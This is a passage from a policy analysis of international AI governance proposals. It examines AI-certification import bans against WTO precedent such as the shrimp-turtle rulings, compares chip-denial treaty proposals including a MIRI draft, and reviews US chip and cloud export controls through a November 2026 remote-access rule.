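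Another result from the same research supports the IAIO better. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If that holds for AI, an IAIO that audited countries and published the results, but left sanctions optional, might achieve little. However, the evidence is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, two of the five environmental treaties in the sample had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, security and other such subjects did. The result therefore rests on comparing two treaties with 31 others, and those two may have differed in many other ways.

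Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy everyone. That is a reason to start the IAIO with a few countries.

### Goods whose supply chains "embody AI"

Trager and colleagues want members to refuse "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. That phrase covers all three stages of the ozone treaty's import bans at once.

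| Stage in the ozone treaty | Outcome | AI equivalent | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemicals | Banned from 1990 | A model, or paid access to one | Who sells it, and from where |
| Products containing them | Banned from 1993 | A car that runs on an uncertified model | The maker's technical files and sworn statements |
| Products made with them | Never banned | An accounting program that a model helped to write | Almost nothing |

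The third row now includes a large part of the world's software. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, according to The Decoder. This code is ordinary text, which programmers edit and mix with their own. An inspector who suspects that a model wrote a passage can't tell which model it was or which country it came from. Companies can already supply a list of a program's components and their versions, but these lists don't include the tools that programmers used to write them.

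Most programs also contain other people's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banking app uses 200 free software packages, and that each has a 2 percent chance of containing some code from an uncertified model. If those chances are independent, the probability that the app is clean is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

So about 98 percent of such apps would break the rule, including nearly all those made in certified countries, and their makers would have no way of knowing. Officials could only enforce the rule selectively, and a foreign company they enforced it against would reasonably suspect it was chosen for being foreign.

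Downloadable models cause a further problem, because anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain it and rename it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to remove its political censorship and published it under a new name. Perplexity disclosed this, but another company could conceal where its model came from. Such a model's country of origin is also unclear. Customs law generally assigns a product to the last country where it was substantially changed, so Perplexity could argue that its version was American.

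Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody audits as a remedy. These audits suit timber because logs, unlike AI models, can't be copied. For AI, they would work only where every company along the chain wants to prove where its model came from.

#### Narrower bans

A ban limited to the first two rows would be much easier to enforce. A developer that sells subscriptions needs a way to collect payment, and usually an app store and corporate customers, and a regulator can reach all of these. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the country's app stores. People in Italy could still download the model and run it themselves, but the full version required expensive hardware, so the order shut out most ordinary users.

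The United States has already tried something close to the second row. A rule that the Commerce Department completed in January 2025 bars carmakers from selling vehicles in the United States if the software for their internet connection or automated driving comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with the 2027 model year. Carmakers must declare that they comply, and officials can investigate false declarations. This is workable because carmakers are few, already keep records on their suppliers, and could lose a huge market by lying. However, the rule generally exempts open-source software, so it has the same gap as the Italian order.

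Narrower bans also put less pressure on the target. If importers refuse only Chinese models and machines that run on them, China's furniture and clothing exporters lose nothing and have no reason to lobby for better AI regulation. A ban on everything made with uncertified AI would hurt those exporters badly. But as ordinary firms adopt AI, that ban would come to cover almost all of a country's exports. Few governments would stop trading with China altogether because its AI regulator had failed an audit, so a ban on AI products alone is the more believable threat.

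### The shrimp ban, lost in 1998 and won in 2001

The shrimp dispute is the closest legal precedent for conditional market access, because the United States judged whole countries. Shrimp trawlers can catch and drown sea turtles. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch fitted inside the net, lets most of them out. In 1989 Congress barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, but exempted shrimp from countries that the State Department certified. The department at first applied the law only to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. Environmental groups sued, and an American court made the department extend the ban worldwide in May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand then complained to the WTO.

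WTO members may not normally ban imports. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows exceptions for certain aims, including conserving exhaustible natural resources. A government that relies on an exception must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids disguised protectionism and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation.

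The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its trade panels, ruled in October 1998 that the American law passed the first test. The ban was closely connected to saving turtles, it exempted shrimp from fish farms and small-scale fishing, and American trawlers had to follow similar rules. The United States failed the second test because of how officials had applied the law.

- They certified only countries with essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever local conditions were like. They even turned away shrimp caught with excluder devices if the country was uncertified.
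- The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to do so with the four complainants.
- Caribbean countries got three years to adapt and the Asian ones about four months. The WTO's own guide, *Understanding the WTO*, adds that the Caribbean countries also received technical and financial help.
- Applicants had no formal chance to answer objections, and a country that failed received no written reasons and could not appeal.

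The judges did not object to the law's aim or to the principle of certifying countries, and Congress never had to repeal the law. Environmentalists still took the ruling as a defeat. Musto and Redgwell (2017), in *United States—Shrimp*, recall that hundreds of people in turtle costumes marched through Seattle during the WTO's 1999 conference there.

New State Department guidelines in July 1999 let a country qualify without excluder devices if its own programme was "comparable in effectiveness". Officials would give credit for other measures, such as protecting turtle nesting beaches. If a country was about to fail, they would explain why, list steps it could take and invite it to send more information. The United States also took part in talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

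Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost. It argued that the United States had to reach an agreement before it could impose a ban. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in its second ruling, *United States* (2001), because it would give every country in the talks "in effect, a veto" over whether the United States complied with trade law. The United States had to make comparable efforts with each group of countries, but the talks did not have to succeed. The judges declined to guess whether Malaysia would qualify for a certificate, since it had never applied for one. They upheld the ban on condition that the United States kept negotiating in good faith.

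### What an AI certificate would need

The 2001 ruling is good news for certification in general, because a country can't stop an import ban merely by refusing to agree to it. But an AI scheme could easily repeat several of the faults from 1998.

The IAIO could not insist on one model of regulation. Trager and colleagues say that their plan could let countries choose how to meet the standard, and that licences are only one approach. A country that relied on strict liability and compulsory testing would need a fair chance to show that these controlled dangerous training runs as well as licences do. That requires a way to measure effectiveness, and the State Department could at least compare how many turtles drowned. AI regulators have no agreed count of near-disasters, so a dispute over whether two systems are equally effective would be hard to settle.

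The founders could start without China, but they would have to try seriously to bring it in and offer it the same preparation time and help as anyone else. Inviting it to sign a finished text would probably not be enough.

A country at risk of losing its certificate would also need to see the case against it, reply, and get a written decision. This conflicts with the plan's secrecy arrangements, because the IAIO may be unable to show the accused government evidence of a prohibited run that came from an intelligence agency. A hearing also takes time, although members could impose temporary restrictions in the meantime.

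Careful developers in uncertified countries are a harder problem. The IAIO would shut them out along with everyone else, much as American officials shut out shrimp from Asian boats that used excluder devices. Those officials had a good argument, that a country could send its turtle-safe shrimp to America and sell the rest elsewhere, but the judges still counted the policy against them. The State Department later admitted such shipments, as the legal commentary *US – Shrimp* explains. An American court held in 2000 that the law didn't allow these shipments, but the Appellate Body looked only at the practice in force. So neither WTO ruling upheld a ban that made no exception for careful producers. An AI scheme could let developers from uncertified countries apply for individual approval from a certified country's regulator. This would be legally safer but would weaken their incentive to lobby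 at home.

### The trade-law appendix

Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that import and export controls on AI are lawful at first sight. They cite the exceptions for protecting life and health in the WTO agreements on goods and services, the exceptions for national security, and a separate agreement that lets governments set technical rules for products. They assume that WTO law covers AI products, which they acknowledge is debatable.

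The controls might have to pass a "necessity test", in which a WTO panel weighs four things:

1. how important the public interest is
2. how much the measure contributes to it
3. how far the measure restricts trade
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The authors think the dangers of AI clearly satisfy the first and would justify heavy restrictions under the third. Whether the controls meet the second and fourth depends on their design, but the authors expect them to pass as long as they reduce the risks.

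That last condition is hard to meet. A ban on AI services from a country that tolerates reckless developers has a fairly clear purpose, but it is much harder to show that refusing an accounting program makes anyone safer, especially if officials can't tell which programs to refuse. On the fourth point, the accused country would argue that members could instead approve models or companies one by one. The IAIO's best reply is that such approvals do nothing about a developer that never exports.

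The appendix cites two disputes as sources for the test, and the defending government lost both. South Korea had made shops sell imported beef separately from Korean beef, although it had milder ways to prevent fraud. The United States had banned online gambling, including services from Antigua. The ban passed the necessity test but failed the opening clause because American law seemed to let domestic companies take bets on horse races online. The United States has no federal licence for training AI models, so it would face the same objection if it banned AI from countries without one.

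The appendix says that the exceptions can "arguably" cover rules about how a product is made, but it doesn't discuss the shrimp rulings. Those rulings help its argument because the shrimp ban was such a rule, based on how the shrimp were caught, and the United States eventually won. They also hurt it because the United States won under the exception for natural resources, which only requires a measure to *relate to* conservation. AI measures would fall under the exception for life and health, which requires a measure to be *necessary*.

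Trager and colleagues also hope that IAIO standards would count as international standards, which get favourable treatment under the agreement on technical rules. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that an organization that countries could join only by invitation was not an international standard-setter for this purpose. An IAIO founded by a few like-minded governments would therefore need to open its membership to every WTO member for its standards to qualify.

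### The security exception and the missing judges

A government could avoid most of these arguments by saying that it acted for national security. The GATT allows any action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and the United States has long maintained that no panel can question such a claim. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first to rule on the exception, rejected that view. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian exports from crossing Russian territory to reach Central Asia. The panel said that each government may largely decide what its security requires, but that a panel must check whether there was a war or "other emergency in international relations" and whether the measure had a plausible connection to it. Russia won easily because the two countries had been in conflict since 2014.

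An AI import ban would have more trouble meeting the emergency requirement than the connection requirement. In December 2022 a panel rejected an American security defence of labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, because relations between the United States and Hong Kong had not deteriorated enough to count as an emergency. The United States and China hold regular talks on trade and AI, which a panel might see as evidence against an emergency. A prohibited training run in progress would make a better case, if the IAIO's members could prove it. The appendix mentions none of this, although it appeared four years after the 2019 ruling.

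The exception matters most for chip supply denial, because the GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans. In December 2022 China requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, over American controls on advanced chips (DS615). The United States answered that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. China had not asked for a panel by mid-2025, so no judge had considered whether a government may withhold AI chips.

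A ruling against the United States would have had little effect anyway. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has lacked enough judges to hear a case since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this after panels in 2022 rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. Even a binding ruling only lets the winner impose trade restrictions of its own, up to the value of what it has lost.

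Other governments have less freedom. The EU and China helped set up a substitute appeals system for trade disputes in 2020, and Japan and the United Kingdom have since joined it. These are among the markets an IAIO would most need. If the EU barred Chinese AI services, China could take it to arbitration that both sides have agreed to treat as final, while the United States could impose the same ban and ignore China's complaint. Only a Security Council decision would remove that risk for everyone, because it would override trade agreements, but China could veto it.

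## Proposals to withhold AI chips from states outside an agreement

The main weakness of an import ban on AI is that officials often can't tell where a piece of software came from. A supplier that wants to enforce an AI agreement can avoid this problem by not selling chips to countries outside it. The IAIO's export rule would withhold chips in this way alongside the import ban. Three other proposals depend much more heavily on withholding chips.

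*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their AI developers, share the benefits of AI, and withhold chips from countries that won't do the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports when the receiving country doesn't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

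The third proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty, with commentary.

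| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and democratic allies | The United States and other chip suppliers | The United States and China |
| What members promise | Safety rules for frontier AI, benefit sharing, joint export controls | Frontier AI rules that meet an international agency's standard, tracking of chips | No training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspected data centres, limits on AI research |
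| Who judges members | An international organization's experts and fellow members | The international agency | The United States and China, by consensus |
| What outsiders lose | Chips, chipmaking machines, possibly cloud access and risky models | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them | Chips and chipmaking machines, but not monitored cloud access |
| What members receive | A choice of AI services, training, computing capacity or cash | A continued supply of advanced chips | The right to own AI chips under inspection |
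| If denial fails | No heavier penalty | No heavier penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |

### China as outsider, applicant or founder

Belfield would build on export controls that the United States and its allies already apply. An International AI Agency, a different body from the IAIO, would set standards for national regulation and check whether countries met them. At first, only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part.

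Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China. He cites hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls and Western fears of Chinese spying. But he also defends the agreement as an improvement for China, which could regain access to chips by proving that it complied. These positions are hard to reconcile, because China would have to open its AI industry to an agency run by its rival's allies and trust them to judge it fairly.

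O'Keefe would let in most states that accept the commitments, though he leaves open whether members must be democracies. Members would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. Experts from a central organization would inspect members, who would also evaluate one another, as they do in FATF. A country that failed these checks could be expelled and lose its access to advanced chips and models. He doesn't say how many votes expulsion would take. He acknowledges that the plan assumes governments will regulate their own industries in good faith, which is doubtful if they come to see their leading AI company as a military asset.

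Scher and colleagues make China a founder of their treaty because they think a halt without it would fail quickly. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries that ignored everyone else might last a couple of years. Their treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

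An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the MIRI treaty by consensus. Either country could therefore veto a finding that it had broken the treaty, or an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, much as the five permanent members can veto Security Council resolutions. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the information the treaty's technical staff collect and letting each run its own verification. The United States might know that China was cheating even if China blocked an official finding.

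The treaty would also need Taiwan's participation because TSMC is based there, but China claims the island and would probably object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### What outsiders would lose

The Secure Chips Agreement would cover very few products. Belfield and others estimated in an earlier paper that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. An excluded country could still buy phones, cars and laptops. Members would record each advanced AI chip from the factory to its destruction, starting with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits would then check for missing chips.

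The MIRI draft goes much further. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to any country outside the treaty. They would also need authorization to sell such a country ordinary computer chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011, and the category includes the main processor in almost any recent phone. Controlling these sales would give members enormous leverage, but it would also affect consumers and businesses that have nothing to do with AI development.

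Scher and colleagues would usually let members buy chips, but even a member would need the consent of the whole Executive Council to buy the equipment for making them. Without this rule, a country could join, build a chip industry with the other members' help and then leave.

The proposals also differ on cloud access. O'Keefe suggests that export controls could expand to cover large amounts of cloud computing. Belfield wants cloud companies to report large jobs for foreign customers. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders keep renting chips inside member countries, because inspectors there could check how the chips were used, but they say members could end the rentals if necessary. Allowing rentals gives outsiders less reason to build their own chips and keeps their work in places where members can stop it. But it weakens the pressure to join, since a country can rent much of what it would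 gain as a member.

### Rewards for joining

A country that has never had many AI chips loses little when suppliers threaten to withhold them. O'Keefe therefore makes benefit sharing one of his three commitments. The states that gain most from AI would have to help the others, especially poorer members. He lists several options:

- subsidized use of leading AI models
- help with adapting models to local needs
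- computing capacity reserved for running models
- training for local staff and institutions
- cash.

O'Keefe wants the recipients to decide which of these would be worth having and to help design the arrangement from the start. He concedes that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's aid programmes have delivered less than promised, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

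Some rewards would also weaken enforcement. A country that receives chips or a copy of a powerful model can keep them after breaking the agreement. Members can much more easily stop a subscription or a monthly payment. The Washington research group CNAS (2025) recommends giving countries access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for computing power of their own.

That advice would preserve American leverage, but a government may not want its hospitals and tax office to depend on a service that foreigners can switch off. Belfield mentions a compromise, chips that exchange data with one another only slowly. A large training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication, while running a finished model needs far less. Suppliers could sell these chips to countries they wouldn't trust with normal ones. This would work only as long as large training runs needed fast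 connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research into training models across scattered groups of chips.

The MIRI treaty offers members less. They could keep their AI chips and run existing models on them, under inspection. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to computing infrastructure as possible incentives. For most governments the main benefit would be confidence that nobody else was building superintelligence, so the offer would appeal mainly to those that already fear it.

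### Sanctions and force in the MIRI draft

The heaviest penalty in Belfield and O'Keefe's proposal is exclusion. Scher and colleagues propose heavier ones because they believe that a single successful violation could kill everyone. If a country inside or outside their treaty seemed to be building superintelligence, members would first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. In an emergency, they could skip the earlier steps.

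A member with credible evidence could attack without the Executive Council's permission. This avoids the veto of the two leading powers, but it also removes most of the restraint on them. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Other members would have promised not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, though the country attacked might not have made that promise.

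The draft bases this right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack or even an imminent threat of one. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could also start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more likely to deter violations, so that nobody has to carry it out.

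The draft also tries to prevent a country from leaving the agreement with its chips. It would require a government to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. But a government that was leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. The draft's authors acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

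### How slowly denial acts

Belfield argues that countries can't get around a ban by stockpiling AI chips, because each generation becomes outdated within a few years, or even months. A company with old chips will struggle to compete with one that keeps buying new ones, but it may still be able to train a dangerous model. A simple example with partly invented numbers shows why.

Suppose two blocs each start with 1 unit of computing power. Suppliers cut off one bloc, which then loses a fifth of its original chips each year as they wear out. The other bloc's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that rate for leading AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), though a whole bloc's stock might grow more slowly.

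Better algorithms let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the denied bloc can use these improvements, the effective power of its chips after *t* years is

(1 − 0.2*t*) × 3ᵗ

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Years of denial | Denied bloc's chips | Other bloc's chips | Denied bloc's chips as a share of its rival's | Denied bloc's effective computing power |
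|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 32% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 3% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 39.1 | 0.5% | 16.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 97.7 | 0% | 0 |

After two years, the denied bloc has only a tenth of its rival's computing power, so denial has worked very well as a way to win a race. But the denied bloc can also do 5.4 times as much as it could when the ban began. If models become dangerous at ten times the original effective power, the denied bloc reaches that point in just under three years. Its rival could have reached it in a little over one, so denial has given the world less than two extra years.

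Complete denial eventually works in this example, because the last chips wear out in the fifth year. But if smugglers and local factories replace half of each year's losses, the denied bloc still has 60% as many chips as it started with after four years. Its effective power is then 48.6, three times what it would have been under complete denial.

A country with a large existing stock of chips may not even need better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, a country that had bought 10,000 of them before the ban could finish in a little over a day. If only 2,000 still worked four years later, it would need about six days. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Every member would have 120 days to move any group of chips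 more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility open to inspectors, but this requirement would not cover chips in countries that never join.

The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would soon make the limit of 16 chips too high. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 could at the start. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this work. But ideas are much easier to hide and smuggle than chips, and governments outside the treaty could hire the researchers who lost their jobs.

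### Home-made chips and chips already delivered

Withholding chips gives the target country a strong reason to make its own, and once it succeeds, suppliers lose their leverage for good. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create this incentive, and that China was, as of 2024, years if not decades from self-sufficiency. A conditional ban might even weaken the incentive, since a country that can get chips by regulating its AI industry has less need to make them. But this only works if the country trusts the offer. A government that has watched the United States tighten its controls year after year may build its own factories anyway, in case it later loses its certificate.

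Suppliers also have less influence over a country that has just received a large delivery. Belfield's remedy is chips that need regular electronic permission to keep working. If their owner broke the agreement, the suppliers would withhold permission and the chips would slow down or stop. Scher and colleagues mention a mutual version, in which the United States and China could each shut down the other's data centres.

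These methods would let members punish a violation within hours instead of waiting for chips to wear out. But they wouldn't work on chips sold without the feature, and owners of chips that have it would try to disable it. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough to resist a capable government. Such chips would also be harder to sell, because buyers would worry that the United States might shut them down over an unrelated dispute, or that hackers might find the off switch. A Chinese chip without a foreign off switch could then be attractive even if it was slower.

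### A suppliers' club and its rivals

Countries that had no say in the rules may not accept them. Belfield expects the same complaints of unfairness and arrogance that critics have made about the NPT. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that could resent the new conditions. They might also suspect that safety was not the only motive. CNAS recommends that the United States build secure data centres with both countries, but with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power.

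The MIRI draft would address part of this complaint by imposing the same limits on the United States and China as on everyone else. But it would give other members very little say. They could suggest amendments, and the Executive Council could change the treaty for all of them without a wider vote.

Excluded countries could also form their own group and certify one another. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which already has nearly as many members as FATF, might serve as a base. Certifying countries would be a new role for it, and it would struggle to replace Western chips while China itself is short of advanced ones. It could offer AI models sooner, since Chinese developers already publish capable ones that anyone can download and that run on chips many countries own.

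A rival club would be especially awkward if some countries joined both, because they could buy chips through one club and pass them on or rent them out to members of the other. The first club would then have to punish these countries, and some might leave. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects more broadly that American efforts to slow China's AI development risk a conflict and have held back a global safety framework. O'Keefe and Belfield could reply that the export controls exist anyway, and that their plans would at least give excluded countries a way back in.

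Some influential American ideas in 2026 have focused more on helping allies than on how those allies regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in June that export controls and transparency laws were no longer enough, citing the ability of his company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in software. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies, protected from autocracies by supply chains and export controls. Anthropic credits export controls with helping democracies keep their lead in computing power. The company has a commercial interest in these controls because they also hold back its Chinese competitors.

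The US government has shown that it can attract partners by offering American technology. In January, Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The same offer might help an AI certification scheme recruit members just as quickly. But if friendship with the United States is enough to get chips, an ally doesn't need to pass an AI law. To reward good regulation with chips, the US government would have to sell them to some countries it distrusts and withhold them from some of its friends.

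## United States controls on chips and cloud access, 2022 to 2026

The United States has withheld its most advanced AI chips from China since October 2022, and these export controls are the closest there has been to a real test of denying a country chips. China is a permanent member of the Security Council with a large AI industry, and it has had four years to find ways around the ban. But the United States has never offered China chips in return for better AI regulation. It sets its controls according to its own security and commercial interests, and a country can gain or lose access without changing any AI law. The controls are therefore better evidence of how denial affects an AI industry than of whether it would persuade a government to regulate one.

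The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues licences. It claims authority over many chips that never enter the United States, because their makers use American design software and machinery. If a factory in Taiwan ships such a chip to China without a licence, it breaks American law and risks losing access to that software and machinery.

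### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced ones. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon designed two chips with slower connections for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's published figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run.

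A year later BIS dropped its connection-speed test and began counting computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. It did so after seeing Chinese companies obtain chips through third countries, and the additions included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to restrict China's ability to modernize its military.

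BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. The Biden administration published it in its last days. It would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence needed for most shipments |
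| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and the UAE | About 50,000 per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost none |

A buyer in the middle tier could import up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. A middle-tier government could double its country's cap by signing a technology security agreement with the United States. Companies could also get approval to build larger data centres. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build around the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and those allied countries.

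The Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to basing access to chips on published rules. A government in the middle tier could see what it had to do to get more chips and decide whether to do it. But the conditions covered protecting chips and models from theft and diversion, and none required a country to license training runs. The tiers also weren't based on any assessment that a country could contest. The rule put Poland and Austria in the middle tier even though France and Germany were in the top one.

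On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS did not say what would replace it. In March 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering a replacement under which the largest chip exports would depend on foreign investment in American data centres or on security guarantees. BIS did not issue a replacement until November 2026, and that rule has no investment condition.

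### Selling the H200 to China

Meanwhile, the United States relaxed its controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, and BIS now reviews license applications case by case.

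An exporter's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its sales of that chip for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep out military users. Applicants must give BIS a list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory.

The testing requirement also raises money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going on to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff on entry. This arrangement has much the same effect as a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

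Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the sales in a BIS press release (2026), saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He reasons that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on American suppliers, while those who can't buy them will help Huawei improve its own chips. This is a serious argument for a country trying to keep its lead, but it wouldn't help an organization trying to reward regulation, because it justifies selling to China however China governs AI.

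The policy has also been erratic. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. It reversed that decision in July and allowed the far stronger H200 in December. Chinese buyers had reason to doubt that the supply would last, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Both factors may help explain why Chinese companies ordered so few H200s in 2026, in addition to the growth of China's own chip industry, which Bessent cited.

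### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent access abroad to chips they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia took advantage of this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

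One of the largest buyers was Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be more than 120,000 chips. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. Press reports in the autumn linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned on 12 November. BIS released its new rule four days later. Chinese AI companies had been trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rule came out.

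#### A limit of 758 chips

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its text refers to "super intelligence" where earlier rules referred to AI, but it covers the same chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is included.

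To get a chip's total processing performance, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the limit with its 758th H100, or with its 334th B200, a newer chip. The limit applies to the total the centre provides to all such companies, and linked data centres count as one.

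At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 757 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days but take more than ten years to finish one of 10²⁶. So a Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power without a licence for a run that the MIRI draft would ban outright, but not enough to train what California's law counts as a frontier model. BIS set the limit to slow Chinese competitors at the frontier, and an agreement meant to catch smaller runs would need a much lower limit.

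#### The customer's customers

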